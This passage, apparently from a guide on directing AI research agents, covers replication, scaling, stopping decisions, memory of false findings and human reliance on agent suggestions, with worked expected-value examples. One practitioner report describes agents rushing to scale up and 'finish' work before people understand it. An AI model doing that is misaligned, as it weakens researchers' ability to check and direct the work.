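| Scale up | Will the effect survive a change of conditions? | The same effect in at least two settings, with the method frozen |
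| Branch out | Has the idea run out, or only this way of pursuing it? | A list of what the agents tried and what they never tried |
| Stop | Would anyone start this line today? | The chance and value of further success, ignoring past spending |

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design proposal without a benchmark, has the system commit to its prediction and to the conditions that would close the research question before it runs each experiment. This takes a few minutes. An experiment that continues a line of research probably isn't worth running if nobody can name a result that would change the next step, even if the work is going well.

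**Replicate.** Let *q* be the chance that a result is false, *d* the chance that a replication would expose this, and *W* the cost of the work that a false result would waste. On average, replicating first saves

q × d × W

If a result has a 20% chance of being wrong and a replication catches 80% of errors, replicating it first saves an expected 160 GPU-hours when one 1,000-hour run will build on it, and 480 when three will. A replication that takes 200 GPU-hours is therefore worthwhile before three such runs but not before one. This calculation assumes that nobody would notice the error during the runs, and it leaves out true results that fail to replicate by chance.

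Results from small experiments may not hold at a larger scale. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the ten-week study, found three training choices whose effects reversed between datasets. One was to stop skipping random layers, which raised the score by 0.46 points on the ten-class pictures but lowered it by 0.60 points with a larger model and 100 classes. Some details of the testing also changed, so scale may not be the only reason. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labelling every finding with the conditions in which it held, and retesting the most important ones when those conditions change. Failures also need these labels, since an idea that failed on a small model may deserve another try on a large one.

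Gao and colleagues provide a good example of scaling up. Their agents first used a single dataset to improve a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, raising the rank correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.747 to 0.840. They then froze the method and applied it to all 217 datasets in the benchmark. The average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700, so the improvement carried over but was about half as large. Gains found on one dataset will probably shrink in other larger runs too.

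**Branching out or stopping.** In the same system, agents go back to discussing directions when a team has run about ten experiments without an improvement. That is a sensible time to talk, but too early to give up. In language-model training, the system took 93 experiments to find its seven improvements, and at that rate ten experiments in a row would all fail almost half the time.

A line of research can still yield improvements after 100 failed experiments. The single agent that found no improvements ran 100 experiments with the same list of dead ends, but never proposed the change that gave the team its first improvement. This is only one comparison, but it suggests giving a stalled line to fresh agents for a short time before closing it.

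Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, and agents may not be much help in ignoring it. Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, gave four small open models decisions in which past costs were irrelevant. Organising the records to make the relevant facts explicit didn't improve any model's choices. Safdar and Saadeldin's decision to stop is a better guide. On the last and hardest set of pictures, two of 18 ideas had worked, for a total gain of 0.26 points. They ended the run without using another week of computing for a full-length test of the winner, because the result wouldn't have changed their conclusions.

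### A false premise in the next brief

A mistake does more damage in a brief than in a report, where it may mislead one reader. If the next brief opens with "The reward for long answers causes most of the drop", every agent will design experiments around that claim, and none will have a reason to test it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that if a finding has steered dozens of experiments, withdrawing it means also withdrawing everything derived from it. The survey discusses two discovery systems that accumulate findings over a long campaign. Neither system's developers measured how well it recovers from a bad finding.

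Tracing an agent's failure to the exact step that caused it is also hard. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), attempts succeed 14.2% of the time on one benchmark and 24.1% on another.

Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it, either. An agent that follows a false rule leaves a record of actions that fit the rule, and another agent looking for lessons in that record may infer the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored lessons from past tasks with agents that used each lesson once and then discarded it. Both kept the raw records. The largest gap was on simulated household tasks, where agents that discarded their lessons succeeded 54.7% of the time and agents that stored them succeeded 26.7% of the time. Agents that discarded their lessons also did better in the other three comparisons, by 3 to 12 points.

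Household chores and online shopping are very different from research, and the experiment used open models weaker than today's best. Safdar and Saadeldin also found that a short summary, which their agent rewrote from time to time, made its later proposals more coherent. So it's probably best to keep summaries but have the agents rewrite each one from the raw results rather than from the previous summary.

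**Marking results as provisional.** In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) suggest treating every AI contribution as provisional until a researcher records one of four decisions: accept, revise, reject or defer. Researchers accept a claim for a stated use, so accepting it for discussion doesn't mean accepting it for publication. They give a reason for each rejection, so that the claim doesn't return unnoticed, and note what is missing when they defer. The paper argues for the method without reporting a trial of it, but using it requires only a notebook.

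The record should also include how the agents found the result. Pan and Chen give the example of two notebooks that both report p = 0.03. One researcher fixed the outcome and sample size in advance, while the other looked at 20 outcomes and stopped when one crossed the threshold. If the outcomes are independent and no effect is real, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 will reach p = 0.03 or lower. When a program worked out such facts from the history and put them beside the result, the four models made valid decisions 9 to 19 percentage points more often across all the tasks.

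For the finding about long answers, the entry in the next brief might read:

Removing the reward for long answers raises admissions of ignorance from 20% to 34%. This finding is accepted for choosing experiments, but not as a reason to change how the company trains its models. It came from the best of 60 experiments and was confirmed once on reserved questions. The tests covered two model sizes, with replies cut off at 2,000 tokens. They did not include a third training run of the larger model or check whether removing a different reward has the same effect. The finding should be rechecked before a second line of work depends on it, or if the model size or the reply limit changes.

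Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend a pause whenever one unchecked assumption supports several conclusions. A simple map of which planned experiments depend on which findings will show where this happens. If three of the next four experiments assume that other rewards don't matter, an experiment to test this by removing a different reward should come first, even if the agents consider it dull. Ding and colleagues note that reusing a stored finding amounts to claiming that it is still true, so someone also has to retire findings that later work has overturned.

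### The pull of the agents' suggestions

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* admits that it's tempting to pick from the agent's list of next steps. One commenter sees agents rush to scale up and believes they are trying to "finish" the work before anyone understands the small version. The same commenter says the general rules that agents draw from single findings are sometimes right, but more often reflect outdated expectations or, less often, a bug. A plausible rule can then close off a productive path without anyone noticing. These accounts are practitioners' reports, not experiments. *Omakase* (2026), which describes a tool that suggests next steps for research projects, also warns that researchers could accept suggestions without verifying them.

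*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) analysed 1,000 ideas from an automated research system whose prompt included the best published results. Of the 350 ideas that named their benchmarks, most favoured ones on which existing methods already score highly. The system is old, but newer ones probably still tend to choose easy tests.

Models also rarely suggest that there may be no effect to find. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 models for hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own papers. The scientists had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did. AI judges also rarely rejected ideas, and gave nearly all of them scores in the upper middle of the scale. A person could therefore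 add an experiment that could disprove the latest finding to every list of next steps.

One remedy is to choose a next step before reading the agents' list. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from pictures of meals, and some had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without its help were right 49% of the time, while those who saw its advice and explanation right away were right 8% of the time.

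Three other designs made people think more by having them decide first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to ask for it. Accuracy on the same questions rose to 27%, with no significant difference between the three. The experiment supports making people think before they accept advice, but doesn't show that deciding first is the best way to do it. People also tended to like the more effective designs less, so a researcher may well abandon the habit of deciding first.

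Deciding first has its own drawback, because people get attached to their answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false news. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time. They found that overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher when a person and an AI judged separately and a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, broke any tie. This arrangement did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

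These tasks have right answers, but the choice of a next experiment usually has none. The tie-breaking method also did worse than AI advice that came with an explanation on a task where people's own accuracy was close to chance, and the researchers in *TASTE* agreed about proposals barely more often than chance unless they felt confident. Still, the routine takes little effort. The person writes down a next step and a reason, then opens the agents' list. If the two differ and a lot of money depends on the choice, a colleague reads the evidence and picks without knowing who suggested what.

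### Three lines and a cheap test

Suppose the person has three possible lines of research. They value success on each one at the most GPU-hours they would give up for it, and they can save unspent hours for a later run. The expected net gain from a line is its chance of success times that value, minus the hours it would use.

| Line | Chance | Payoff | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
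| A. Find a smaller reward for long answers that does no harm | 60% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| B. Explain the six points still missing | 30% | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| C. Train the model to predict its own mistakes before it answers | 20% | 5,000 | 600 | 400 |

The budget of 1,000 hours covers any two lines but not all three. A and C are the best pair, with an expected gain of 700. A and B are the two lines most likely to succeed, but their expected gain is only 500.

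For 50 hours, an agent could first test whether a detector that reads the model's internal activity can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, line C probably has nothing to work with. Suppose that 90% of ideas that would work pass such a test, and so do 40% of ideas that wouldn't. The chance of a pass is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

After a pass, line C's chance of success rises to 0.18/0.5, or 36%, and its expected gain to 1,200. Together with A, that makes 1,500. After a failure, C's chance falls to 4% and it would lose 400 hours on average, so the person runs A and B for 500. The expected gain with the test is

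0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 500 = 1,000

which is 300 more than without it. The test is well worth its price of 50.

The 20% was a guess, though, and the test's value depends on it:

| Line C's real chance | Best gain without the test | Best gain with it, before paying for it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 2,200 | 2,230 | 30 |

At a 5% chance, line C wouldn't be worth running even if it passed the test. At 50%, the line is so attractive that a failed test would barely weaken the case for running it. The test is worth running at any chance from about 9% to 48%, so a person who can't say whether the chance is 10% or 40% should still run it. If they consider 5% and 35% equally likely, they can use the average of 20%, because only the average matters for a single launch. But that average may be too high, because the line that looks best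 is often one that somebody has overestimated, just as a winning score tends to include some luck.

Knowing how good the test is can matter more. If 80% of the ideas that wouldn't work also pass, the test's value falls from 300 hours to 44, fewer than it takes to run. Trying the test on a few old ideas whose outcomes are known would give some idea of how good it is.

### Room for bold ideas and odd results

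Many people would pass over Line C because it has the lowest chance of success, even though it has the highest expected gain. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, whether scientists wanted to pursue an idea depended about two and a half times as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel it was. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own work. Agents can be just as cautious, as the plateau in the ten-week study showed. If the person and the agents both prefer safe ideas, neither will correct the other.

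A separate budget for bold ideas avoids this problem because those ideas then compete only with one another. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend such a budget, and also suggest pursuing two or three rival designs at once and dividing the experiments between them. They haven't tested either proposal. In the last stage of their run, they required bold structural ideas, and the success rate fell to 12% from about a third in earlier stages. The task had also become harder, so the boldness of the ideas may not fully explain the drop, but a person who reserves money for bold ideas should expect most to fail.

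Odd results need their own budget because following them up rarely looks like the best use of the next experiment. In the ten-week study, an early experiment split the attention operation into several parallel parts, called heads. This usually helps, but here accuracy fell by 1.13 points. A process that records only improvements would have treated this as a failure. Much later, the agent tried again at a different depth, saw another drop, and worked out why attention between channels might differ from the usual kind. Other researchers had already published a similar finding, but the agent reached it by following up a failed experiment.

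The new model might admit ignorance more often than the old one on one of the question sets in the run on admitting ignorance. An average over all the sets would hide this exception, which may be a scoring bug or may show what protects a model from the problem. If line C passes its test, then A, C and the test together take 950 hours, and the person could use the remaining 50 to find out which it is. If C fails, the plan has 250 spare hours and no bold idea left, and the person could keep most of those hours for another long shot instead of adding them to A and B.
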